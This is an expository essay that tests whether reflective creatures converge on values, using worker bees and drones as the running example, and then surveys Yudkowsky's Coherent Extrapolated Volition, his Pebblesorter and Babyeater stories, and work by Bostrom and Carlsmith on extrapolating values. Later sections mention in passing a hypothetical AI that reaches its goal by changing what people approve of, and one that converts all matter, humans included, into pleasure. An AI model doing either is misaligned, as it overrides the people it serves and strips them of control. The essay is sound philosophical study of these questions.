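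Worker bees are already rather like the unselfish planet's inhabitants. Crisp's principle would also give them a reason to be gentle, so if two ways of removing drones were equally good for the colony, they should choose the one that hurt less. But the principle doesn't specify how much weight this reason has if the gentler way uses up some honey. And a worker who saw no value in a drone's happiness would deny that she was wasting anything. Crisp now thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally capable people disagree with them.

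### What would benevolence promote?

Even if the bee accepted that every individual's good matters equally, she would still need to know what an individual's good is. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) thinks this question undermines de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument.

Kahane had already warned that an evolutionary argument against parents' partiality would also threaten the belief that suffering is bad, which is where most people would start. He thinks natural selection explains this belief better than it explains almost any other. The ideas about the good life most likely to survive such an argument would be peculiar, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. Benevolence would then mean spreading these as widely as possible, which is not what Singer has in mind.

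De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if evolution discredited every theory of well-being equally, people could go back to whatever other reasons they had for preferring one. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities is best.

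Utilitarians could say that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, even though natural selection led people to think so. Kahane replies that many parents would say the same about putting their children first. He thinks any successful defence of the belief that suffering is bad will probably work for partiality too.

A worker bee illustrates the difficulty. If she had ideas like those of Wilson's termites, she might believe that the good of any bee, drone or worker, consists in being useful to the colony. In autumn, a drone can be useful only by leaving, so she could count his good as much as her own and throw him out for his own sake.

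Mogensen and MacAskill answer Kahane with an example about uncertainty. A villain will electrocute two people unless a woman electrocutes one. She is 70% confident in utilitarianism, which favours doing it, and 30% confident in a theory that forbids it. She is also only 30% confident that pain is bad. If pain is bad, each theory gives 25 points to the option it favours and 5 to the other, and if it isn't, both theories give each option 15. Weighting the points by her confidence gives 16.2 for electrocuting one person and 13.8 for refusing. Her doubts about pain don't change which option scores higher, because the options tie if pain isn't bad.

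This works only if nothing but pain is at stake. Suppose that, on the theory that forbids electrocution, electrocuting someone violates their rights even when it is harmless, and that refusing gets 20 points and electrocuting 10 if pain doesn't matter. If the woman is 90% confident that pain doesn't matter, refusing scores higher, at 15.95 to 14.05. A worker bee is in a similar position, since she thinks the colony's survival matters whether or not pain does. The more she doubts that pain is bad, the more her actions will depend on her concern for the colony.

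Kahane mentions giving up realism as another way out. Street thinks anti-realists can go on believing that suffering is bad even though evolution explains the belief. But they can keep their partiality for the same reason. Kahane says universal benevolence is consistent with anti-realism but very hard to defend if moral truth depends on people's sentiments, since many of these are partial. So on Street's view of value, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument gives a bee who cares nothing for drones no reason to start caring about them.

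### One's own pain

The badness of pain still looks like the best candidate for something every reflective creature would agree on. Ben Bramble, a philosopher who defends de Lazari-Radek and Singer against Kahane, thinks evolution may not explain why we hate pain. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, Bramble (2017) suggests that perhaps the earliest creatures that could feel pain already hated it, because it is bad and even simple animals can tell. On this account, injury didn't hurt at first, but some animals happened to feel pain when injured, and because they hated pain, they avoided injury and survived. Most people assume instead that injuries already hurt and that natural selection then made animals hate the feeling.

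If so, any creature that felt pain would hate it, whatever its ancestry. But the feeling and the hatred might have evolved together, as a single alarm for many kinds of damage. Bramble admits that this would discredit the belief that pain is bad. He finds the hypothesis implausible because any feeling could have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems to *deserve* hatred. Yet an animal would be less likely to ignore an alarm that seemed to deserve attention, so natural selection might also have produced the impression that pain deserves hatred.

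Street argues that pain is no help to realists, however they define it. They might define it as a type of sensation, such as the one a broken leg causes, regardless of how the creature feels about it. A creature could then enjoy pain. Street imagines a patient whose medicine makes him like the sensation in his leg. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. If a realist insists that it does, Street asks how natural selection came to give nearly everyone an attitude that matches this independent truth, and the realist faces her original dilemma again.

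Realists might instead say that a sensation is a pain only if the creature feels driven to stop it. Some patients report after certain drugs or operations that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and on this definition they are no longer in pain. The definition makes it very plausible that pain is bad for whoever feels it, but it also makes that badness depend on the creature's attitude towards the sensation, as anti-realists believe.

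In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune objects that realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never claimed that pain would be bad for someone who didn't mind it. He prefers to define realism as the view that truths about value don't depend on what anyone *believes or judges*. A realist in this sense can accept that pain is bad because creatures mind it, as long as it would be bad even if they all believed it wasn't.

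Street's argument suggests a modest convergence that anti-realists can accept, whichever definition of realism is better. If pain is by definition a sensation that a creature wants to stop, then every creature that feels pain starts out with an attitude against its own pain. Apes and bees would share this attitude despite their different histories. The worker bee might give it up after reflection, since she could come to think that her pain matters only when it interferes with her work. But she would give it up only for the sake of something else she valued, and nothing she valued would require that if the pain did nothing for the colony.

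This wouldn't help the drone. Street deliberately discusses only whether someone's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it. A worker and a human could agree that a drone's pain is bad for him, and that he has every reason to try to get back into the hive, but still disagree about whether anyone else has a reason to let him in.

### Everyone's pain

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu says he thinks people can learn the value of everyone's pleasure and pain by starting with their own. They do this through phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience to see what it is like. He says that someone who attends to her pleasure learns that it is good, just as someone who attends to a sound she hears learns that it has a volume. She can be confident about this because introspection is reliable about experience in general, and if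 she doubted it, she would have to doubt whether she knew what any of her experiences were like. She should then expect other people's pleasure to be good, in the same way that she should expect the sounds they hear to have volume.

Sinhababu combines this with a sceptical argument about all other moral beliefs. People have disagreed so widely about slavery, genocide and the treatment of women that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* gives an example from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. Homer treats this as part of a happy ending, and no god or man in the story thinks the women worth avenging. If introspection is the only reliable source of moral belief, pleasure is probably the only good thing, which is called ethical hedonism.

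A worker bee who felt pleasure could introspect as well as anyone. She would find that her pleasure feels good to her, and she could infer that a drone's pleasure feels good to him. But to reach Sinhababu's conclusion, she would also have to find that pleasure is good in a sense that makes more of it worth having, whoever feels it, and it isn't obvious that she would. The comparison with sound doesn't settle this. If she learned that a noise sounded loud to a drone, she would know something about his experience, but it wouldn't follow that she should do anything about the noise.

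Sinhababu can reply that goodness is part of the experience itself, like volume, so it makes no difference whose experience it is. In a separate argument, he defines the good as what should please every possible creature that has feelings such as hope or horror and takes them to represent reality. He thinks a creature should feel pleasure only at what pleasure accurately represents, just as someone should see a triangle only when there is one. What pleasure represents can be the same for all creatures only if it is pleasure itself, because the causes of pleasure vary too much between them. On this view, a bee delighted by a drone's suffering would be misperceiving it.

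He does not claim that every creature would discover this. He says that humans differ dramatically in what pleases them, and that possible creatures differ even more. He also assumes that moral facts are objective and sets constructivism aside. If he is right, a bee and a human who both introspected perfectly should become hedonists. But if value instead depends on each creature's own attitudes, a worker bee can know exactly how a drone feels and have no reason to care. Even as a hedonist, she would have no objection to killing him painlessly if his death gave the colony more happiness than he would have had by living.

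Parfit once suggested a different way to argue from concern for one's own pain to concern for other people's. Egoists think it irrational to care less about a pain just because it will come later. Parfit asked why it should be more rational to care less about a pain because someone else will feel it. According to Singer and de Lazari-Radek, he came to think this argument had some force but was not decisive, since most people find it hard to believe that they have no special reason to care about themselves.

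The argument addresses people who care about their own pain but not about other people's. A worker bee may not care much about her own pain or other bees'. If she minds pain only when it makes a bee less useful, she already treats her own pain and her brother's alike.

### Starting from the premise that survival is good

Other realists accept that natural selection did not track the truth about value, but deny that people's values could be mostly right only by coincidence. They look for a third factor that explains both why natural selection favoured a belief and why the belief is true.

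The philosopher David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection led people to value things that helped them survive, such as food, health and friends. If survival is good, things that promote it tend to be good too, so people's values will often be right even though their ancestors never detected any truths about value.

Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. He thinks natural selection made people value food, sex and their children's welfare largely by making them enjoy these things. If pleasure is good, whatever evolution made people enjoy became good for them at the same time. He grants that evolution also gave people tendencies this argument doesn't cover, such as favouring their own group, but thinks these influence people's beliefs less, since many people reject them.

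Skarsaune doesn't try to prove his premise. If it is false, he says, then most of our beliefs about value are probably false too, but realists would have had to admit that anyway. So Street's dilemma doesn't harm realism, whether the premise is true or false.

In his version, Erik Wielenberg argues that if there are rights at all, any creature with certain mental capacities has them. Believing that one has rights requires those capacities, so anyone who believes that she has rights is correct.

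A worker bee could use Enoch's argument just as well. She could start from the premise that a colony's survival is good, and that an individual's survival is good only if it helps a colony. Natural selection led her to value things that keep colonies alive. If her premise is true, throwing out drones in autumn is good, and it is no coincidence that she thinks so. She could also adapt Wielenberg's argument by claiming that any creature able to understand what a colony is has a duty to serve one. A worker must understand what a colony is to believe she has this duty, so if her claim is true, every worker who believes she has the duty is right.

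The worker bee could accept Skarsaune's premise as it stands. Natural selection might have made her enjoy feeding larvae and driving out drones. These pleasures would then be good for her, and the drone's pain would be bad for him. A human could agree with all of this, and the two would then share a theory of what is good for whom. But the human would still want to save the drone, and the worker would still want him gone.

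Defenders of such arguments say that people have to rely on some of their convictions, because they couldn't show that even eyesight or arithmetic was reliable without trusting it to some extent. Kahane doesn't try to settle whether this is fair, but he points out that if it is, people with strong convictions about putting their own families first can use the same defence. Bees could use it too, and if the worker's premise contradicts the human's, a realist has to say that at least one of them is wrong. The argument can't show either of them which. It may explain how a creature that starts with roughly the right values could know that it has them, but it gives a creature that starts with the wrong ones no way to correct them.

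### Parfit on agreement

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit predicted that people would have similar beliefs about reasons and morality if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Michael Smith had defined reasons partly in terms of such convergence. Parfit, a realist, thought that truths about reasons don't depend on anyone's agreement, but he admitted that if people still disagreed deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to believe that they could recognise such truths.

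Parfit's prediction implies that anyone who still disagrees has missed a fact or an argument, is using a different concept, or has something distorting her judgement. A perfectly reflective bee hasn't missed any facts or arguments. If she means something different by "good", she is not a counterexample to Parfit, but she doesn't agree with humans either. They are talking past each other, as Street said of people and insects who rigidify their words.

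Parfit's remaining option is to say that the worker's judgement is distorted. He could say that natural selection distorted it by making her hate drones. But natural selection also made humans love their own children, and he thought people do have reasons to care more about those close to them. He could instead call her hatred a distortion because it leads her to a false conclusion. Then his prediction would be true whatever she thought, because he would count any disagreement with the truth as a sign of distortion. To avoid this, he would need a way to recognise distortion without first deciding who is right about drones.

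An anti-realist could make the same prediction about humans, on the ground that they already share a good deal of sympathy. That sympathy would be no reason to expect bees to converge with us. A realist has more reason to expect this, but only if she believes that bees could perceive the truth about value despite their evolutionary history.

A worker bee who agreed with Parfit about everything might still not spare her brother. Parfit thought that people have both impartial reasons and reasons to favour themselves and those close to them, and that neither kind always outweighs the other. He imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. Saving the stranger would be slightly better impartially, but he thought you would have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek disagree, because the stranger has more to lose.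 If Parfit is right, a worker could accept that a drone's suffering gives everyone a reason to help him and still have sufficient reason to put her colony first in a hard winter.

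## Proposals to extrapolate humanity's values, 2004 to 2014

While philosophers argued about whether ideal reflection could explain what value is, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to use it to define a goal for an AI. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had helped to found the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation. He expected that people would eventually build an AI much more intelligent than themselves, and that its goal would decide humanity's future. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want after something like idealized reflection.

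The proposal, usually called CEV, is not a definition of "good", and Yudkowsky wrote that the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority. But if reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same values, the result depends on whose attitudes the AI starts from.

### What the AI would work out

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means using a detailed model of their mind to work out what they would want under better conditions.

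CEV does this for everyone alive. The AI works out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The first two conditions resemble Railton's and Brandt's. The third takes into account people's wishes about their own character. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. The fourth condition is included because people influence one another, often for the better, so the AI shouldn't model each person thinking alone.

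Fred's hatred drops out only because he has other attitudes that count against it. Darwin's worker bee may have no such attitudes. She thinks killing drones is a sacred duty, and she may hope to become better at it. Growing up farther together with thousands of sisters who agree with her would do little to change her view.

### When people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to mean that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly oppose them. A strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. He also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people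 from destroying the cheesecake they have.

Where humanity's choices are unpredictable, the AI is supposed to leave the options open. If nothing coheres, humanity wants nothing in this sense, and the AI should shut down safely rather than invent an answer.

Yudkowsky thought there would be more agreement than present conflicts suggest, because some disputes rest on mistakes of fact and he expected many hatreds to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes were compatible. But hatreds cancel out only when people hate different targets. In a hive where every worker wants the drones gone, the hatreds of the workers, who far outnumber the drones, would add up.

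Yudkowsky admitted that something similar could happen among humans. Perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind on reflection, and the other 80% would vote to exclude them, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. A correspondent found this very uncomfortable and wanted rights that no majority could remove. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could learn of such rights only from people who believed in them, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. But he allowed for a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

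The *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page on the LessWrong Wiki reports that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it. In the text itself he made a narrower retraction, saying that he had confused a description of a good world to live in with an AI's first task, which was to ask what sort of world, or what sort of AI, people would want. His rules for weighing wishes belonged mostly to the description. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the central idea that the AI should act to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

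### Why start from humanity?

Yudkowsky thought that the programmers deserved no more say than anyone else, and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. To find a fair rule, he imagined what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building such an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake, and what they would advise him to do. The two sides would reject each other's values but could agree to extrapolate everyone's values, since each would expect humanity to end up agreeing with it.

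That reasoning might extend beyond our species. If intelligent bees were building an AI too, we would want them to include us, and they would want us to include them. But no other animal on Earth can build an AI or negotiate over one. Yudkowsky would start with living humans and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees get a say later. Chimpanzees would then depend on humans' concern for them, much as the drones depend on the workers' concern.

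Yudkowsky had another reason to start with human minds, which is that the standard for judging people has to come from somewhere. Someone who fears that most people are rotten is comparing them with an idea of something better. A human brain produced that idea, and an AI can find it only by looking at humans. The AI could look at every possible mind instead, but Yudkowsky did not believe that any argument would persuade them all, so their wishes would hardly cohere.

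This also explains how CEV deals with moral realism. If a moral argument were so clear that any open-minded human would accept it, the extrapolated humans would accept it too, and the AI would act on it. Yudkowsky doubted that such an argument existed. CEV would miss any moral truth that humans would miss even after perfect reflection.

### Why humans might agree

CEV would have little to act on if humans began with values as different as those of apes and bees. Yudkowsky referred in 2004 to humanity's "shared emotional psychology", and he later gave an evolutionary reason for believing in it in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky 2008). It runs as follows:

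1. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or an emotion, needs many genes working together.
2. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If an adaptation needs six genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only about one individual in a million will have all six.
3. A gene that is useful only alongside another gene therefore gains little until the other is common. Complex adaptations have to evolve gene by gene, with each gene becoming nearly universal before the next can spread.
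4. So nearly every member of a sexually reproducing species has the same complex adaptations, including those of the brain. The main exception is a difference between the sexes, where selection favours different traits in each.

The argument draws on Tooby and Cosmides's *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They set out to explain how humans could share one nature when every individual is genetically unique, and concluded that genetic differences between people are mostly differences of degree within a universal design. In their view, most inherited differences in personality aren't adaptations. Many may be side effects of selection for varied body chemistry, which makes it harder for parasites to spread.

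Readers of Yudkowsky's post thought he had overstated his case. A gene can begin to spread when only 20% of the population has the gene it depends on, as long as it does no harm in the other 80%. Selection can also preserve several types indefinitely if each does better when rare, and some readers suggested that human personalities vary partly for this reason.

Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that humans would converge, because differences of degree can be enough to lead two agents to different values after reflection. In the illustration with numbered attitudes, a small change in the strength of one preference determined whether the human-like agent went on favouring her family. Two people with all the same emotions could still differ by that much.

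A shared design can also produce very different creatures. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology from the attitudes she ends up with, which also depend on her surroundings. To show how development responds to the environment, they use the example of a female ant, which becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats. If ants could reflect, workers and queens with the same genes might start from opposite views about who should breed. One reader of Yudkowsky's post also noted that nobody can settle a dispute between humans by calling one side's view contrary to human nature, since a human holds it.

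The argument implies nothing about unity between species. Apes and bees, for example, don't interbreed, so it gives no reason to expect that they share any complex emotion.

### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between species with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky 2008). The Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, and they eat, mate and work for the sake of the heaps. Nobody knows why, though the narrator suggests that sexual selection may have started it by accident.

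The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but they agree about small ones, such as 23 or 29. A great leader once built a heap of 91 pebbles, and his followers copied it for centuries until educated people came to feel that it was wrong. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the side that had favoured 1,957 conceded.

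The reader can work out, though the Pebblesorters can't, that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103. The Pebblesorters have made real progress towards a standard that was implicit in their judgements from the start, so their Heap Relativists are wrong to believe that opinions about heaps merely drift with fashion. Michael Smith cited agreement reached through argument as evidence that all rational agents would converge. The Pebblesorters have a history of such agreement, but it is no evidence that anyone else would come to care about prime numbers.

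Because their smarter civilisations have built better heaps and their less intelligent relatives build worse ones, they wrongly assume that a superintelligent AI would see at once that a heap of 8 is incorrect. So they rush to build such an AI without giving it any particular goal. It could certainly learn which heaps they call correct, but knowing this would give it no reason to build them.

### What "right" refers to

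In other blog posts from that summer, including *The Meaning of Right* and *No License To Be Human*, Yudkowsky gave a matching account of human morality. He argued that the human word "right" refers to a particular standard, which concerns things like life, happiness, freedom and fairness, while the Pebblesorters' word refers to being prime. The two species therefore don't disagree about what is right, because Pebblesorters are interested in which heaps are prime, and not, as humans are at their best, in what is right.

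He did not mean that "right" is short for "what humans want". In his view, people can be mistaken about what is right, as the Pebblesorters were about 91. Rewriting everyone's brain would not make murder right, just as altering a pocket calculator would not change the sum of 2 and 3. People would only stop asking what is right and ask something else.

### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky wrote the science-fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* partly to illustrate these ideas. In its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (Yudkowsky 2009), a human spaceship meets a species that eats most of its children. The children are old enough to talk, and they scream and run away. Their parents love them and regard overcoming that love as the noblest thing anyone can do. The aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

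The ship's psychologist reconstructs how this happened:

1. The aliens' ancestors had hundreds of offspring at a time, as many fish do.
2. They learned to farm while they were only about as intelligent as chimpanzees, and the adults of each tribe raised their young together in one pen.
3. There was never enough food for all the young. Each parent gained by putting more children in the pen, but the tribe ended up with more healthy adults if it killed most of them early.
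4. Tribes therefore punished parents who hid or spared their own children, much as human tribes punish traitors.
5. Emotions evolved to support this rule. As their societies became more complex, evolution adapted the same emotions to serve honour, friendship and loyalty.

A reader called Carl argued that the aliens' baby-eating probably wouldn't evolve. Parents who could recognise their own young well enough to spare them could also feed them separately, and tribes that did this would waste less food and have fewer idlers. Yudkowsky pointed to the policing of egg-laying in ant colonies, but admitted that he had wanted baby-eating aliens and made up an evolutionary history to fit, so the story isn't evidence about what evolution produces. Carl still thought there were probably many other evolutionary paths to values at least as abhorrent. What such creatures would conclude on reflection also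 doesn't depend on how likely they are to evolve.

The Babyeaters have already reflected a good deal. They have science, probability theory and a long peace, which began when they accepted that a large group could make an honest mistake without deserving extermination. Humans and Babyeaters reason alike about when to cooperate with a stranger who might attack. The aliens could now alter their biology so that each couple had only one child, but they choose not to because they think the killing gives life its meaning.

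When the Babyeaters learn that humans don't eat babies, they send a long, careful argument for starting. They claim to rely on principles that any species should accept. For example, they argue that having hundreds of children and eating nearly all of them would make humans evolve faster and so survive longer. A human officer asks whether the Babyeaters have tried having thousands of children, which would be better still by this reasoning, but they haven't. The psychologist explains that they were eating babies millions of years before they knew about evolution. They value the practice itself, not the evolutionary benefit that produced it, much as Darwin's bee might hate her brothers without thinking of the hive.

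An ideally reflective Babyeater would have to give up this argument, but she could go on eating children without it. One reader of the story expected the Babyeaters to outgrow the custom. Their love for their children gives this some support, since they already feel it and it opposes the killing. But they also wish to overcome that love, because they believe a good person does, and under Yudkowsky's third condition this wish would count in the same way as Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred.

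The result would also depend on which Babyeaters an AI extrapolated. Their children don't want to die, and the adults eat about ten children per adult each year. If the AI counted the children's current wishes, the killing might stop. If it worked out what they would want as adults, they would probably approve of the killing, although nearly all of them will never grow up. In 2004, Yudkowsky had considered a milder version of this problem with human babies. He feared that extrapolating a baby's mind by itself would lead to something other than a human adult, and he was inclined to let the extrapolated majority decide what babies should become. A majority of adult Babyeaters would make that decision very differently from human parents.

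### A question of wording?

Yudkowsky's account of "right" closely resembles rigidifying, which fixes the meaning of "good" by our actual attitudes. His account is closest to Vallentyne's version, which draws a comparison with the word "water". Under both accounts, humans can say that eating children would be wrong even if we had evolved to love it.

Street's reply to rigidifying applies here too, because the Babyeaters can rigidify their own word. Once everyone understands both words, the humans and the aliens agree about which acts are "right" in the human sense and which are "good" in the alien sense, but their conflict remains and the children are still in danger.

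Yudkowsky could accept all of this. In his view, when a human asks whether the human standard is really better than the Babyeaters', the word "better" already refers to the human standard, so the answer is yes. He saw no further question to ask. This position is consistent, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the Babyeaters have missed something. The humans in the story briefly wonder whether they could convince the aliens of their error, and the officer responsible for the crew's sanity gently replies that he doesn't think it works that way.

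The wording matters for an AI because a machine with the goal of doing whatever people approve of could succeed by changing what they approve of, as the government did with the drug that made everyone approve of torture. CEV makes this harder because it refers to the humans who exist now. But this protection doesn't depend on what those humans are like, so Babyeater programmers could protect their own values in the same way.

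### Bostrom's alternative

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared CEV with the simpler idea of building an AI to do what is morally right and relying on its intelligence to find out what that is. He thought the simpler idea had several advantages. Programmers would not have to decide how much agreement counts as coherence, or whether to include embryos, animals or extraterrestrials among those whose wishes the AI extrapolates. The AI would also do the right thing even if humanity's extrapolated wishes were vile.

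One disadvantage of having an AI do what is morally right is that philosophers don't agree on what "morally right" means, or on whether anything is. Bostrom suggested that an AI which concluded that there were no suitable moral truths could fall back on CEV or shut itself down. Another disadvantage is that people might hate the result. If pleasure were the only good, the AI might convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom preferred to keep one galaxy for humanity and give up the rest. He therefore considered a compromise, in which the AI does what humanity's extrapolated volition prefers among the actions that are morally permissible.

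How much these choices matter depends on whether reflective creatures would converge on the same values. If they would all come to see the moral truth and want to act on it, as Sidgwick's modern followers might hope, CEV and the moral instruction would lead to much the same future, and it would hardly matter whether the AI started from humans, bees or Babyeaters.

If there is a moral truth but reflection doesn't reliably lead to it, CEV could give humans something wrong because they would want it on reflection. The moral instruction would give them what was right even if they would have rejected it after thinking perfectly clearly, so people who chose it would be trusting a truth that their own best reasoning might never reveal.

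If there is no such truth and different species would reach different values through reflection, an AI looking for one would find nothing, unless "right" means what Yudkowsky thinks it does. On his view, a human who tells the AI to do what is right is referring to the standard implicit in human values. The AI would have to extrapolate those values to find out what the standard requires, so it would do roughly what CEV recommends. If a Babyeater gave her own AI the corresponding instruction, it would extrapolate Babyeater values and fill the galaxy with parents who eat their children.

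## What contingency implies for extrapolating humanity's values, 2018 to 2026

An AI that extrapolated human values and one that extrapolated Babyeater values could both work perfectly and produce futures with little in common. Since 2018, several writers have asked what people should do if values are contingent in this way, and whether two humans, or even one human who reflected twice, might end up as far apart as the humans and the Babyeaters.

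### Values for humans only

If creatures with different evolutionary pasts would reach different values on reflection, an AI that extrapolated humanity's values would learn what humans would want on reflection but nothing about what bees ought to want. This needn't be a defect, since a diet can be good for humans even if it would kill a bee. Yudkowsky had also said from the start that the AI's conclusions would have no moral authority.

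But values, unlike diets, concern what happens to others. If humanity's extrapolated wish were to rescue every drone in the galaxy, the hives would have to live by a standard that no amount of reflection would lead them to accept.

In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the feeling that something is missing from the view that what a person should do depends on her own contingent concerns, suitably idealized. Many people he knows hold this view, but others doubt that it can account for the authority morality seems to have. His test case is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If reasons come from an agent's own concerns, people can fight this AI, but they can't truthfully tell it that it has a reason to stop.

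How much this matters depends on what people hoped to get from extrapolation. A human who cares about drones can go on protecting them even if the bees have no reason to, but he loses a justification he could offer the bees. Yudkowsky's case for extrapolating everybody, al-Qaeda included, was that each side would expect humanity to end up agreeing with it. A human and a bee who know they will never agree have no such reassurance, so they will have to bargain or fight.

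### Choosing a method of reflection

In 2021, Carlsmith described a problem that arises even when we consider only humans. Most of the debate had been about S, the starting attitudes in the formula endpoint = R(S, F). Carlsmith asked what makes one R, or method of revision, the right one if there is no independent truth about value to discover.

He begins with a paperclip maximizer whose goal is written in one place in its program. Its designers could make it smarter and better informed, then check that the goal hadn't changed. They wouldn't need to idealize it to find the goal, because they could read it in the program. Humans have a messy mix of desires, habits and half-formed principles, which idealization has to make coherent. On this theory, the result defines the person's real values, so nobody can check it against them.

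Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the universe with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain the appeal to anyone with a human brain, though he says the patterns are a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he would also agree if that process had brainwashed him.

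A less exotic case is a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns nearly every reader into an egoist. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She could see the change as gaining an insight she lacks or as a kind of mental hijacking, and she can't tell which it is just from knowing exactly how the novel would change her.

She might say the right method is whichever one gives her all the facts, but the order in which she learned them might affect her conclusions, as it might for Rawls's reflector. And if the facts she has now don't settle how to weigh kindness against loyalty, it isn't clear why learning the rest would. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. Anything that could hold that much information would hardly be an ant any more, and few people would consult it about how to treat ants. He wonders whether the same is true of humans.

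She could instead use whatever method she favours. This seems to respect her own attitudes, but she may be torn between several methods, or she may favour one that would lock in her present prejudices before she had learned much. It also gives some of her attitudes power over the others. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's hatred of Steve is left out because Fred wishes to be rid of it. Both are Fred's desires, and Carlsmith asks of a similar case why the desire about a desire should take priority.

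Someone who says the right method of reflection is the one she would choose after ideal reflection is reasoning in a circle, because she must already know the right method to know what counts as ideal reflection. It is also not enough that she would approve of a method after using it. A method that turned her into a paperclip maximizer would probably pass that test, because she would then be glad to have become one.

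Carlsmith allows that all sensible methods of idealization may lead to roughly the same place, but he thinks people could also live with a good deal of indeterminacy. Hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that these would be mistakes for him, even if those versions disagree about much else. Beyond that, he thinks a person has to make some choices that create her values rather than discover them. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self.

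An AI that extrapolates values needs a method of reflection, R, before it starts, so evolution influences the result both through the attitudes people begin with and through the methods they trust. Human programmers might expect people to think best when each has some time alone, while bees might regard any conclusion a worker reached by herself as a sign of illness. CEV partly remedies this by having the AI act only where extrapolated wishes agree and leave other matters open. If the AI tried many methods and acted only on what their results had in common, indeterminacy would limit what it did without making its actions arbitrary, though someone would still have to choose the methods.

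### How far apart could two humans end up?

Humans might also disagree with one another after perfect reflection. Carlsmith discusses this in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) using extremal Goodhart, a pattern in which two standards that lead to similar choices in ordinary cases can lead to very different ones when someone pursues either to the extreme.

The blogger Scott Alexander compared moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco, which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think people should give to charity and not rob the poor. But with unlimited power, Alexander joked, the utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer would have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

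Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile in this sense, so that losing a single part of them could make the future worthless. If people could no longer be bored, for example, they might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be content with such a future. If they would still be content after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are not much better than paperclip maximizers. Even two people who wanted to maximize pleasure might settle on slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each would see the other's universe as a waste.

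Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already explained why an AI's reflection might go astray. Soares expected the first AI minds to be messy, so their final goals would depend on exactly how they resolved their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky added that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing corrects goals in the same way. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans. Their minds are messy too, and if anti-realism is true, nothing outside them corrects their basic values either.

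He then points out that if small differences are fatal, nobody can trust anyone else with the future. A woman couldn't even trust herself next year, because a book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might have changed her slightly, so the only safe ruler would be the person she is now.

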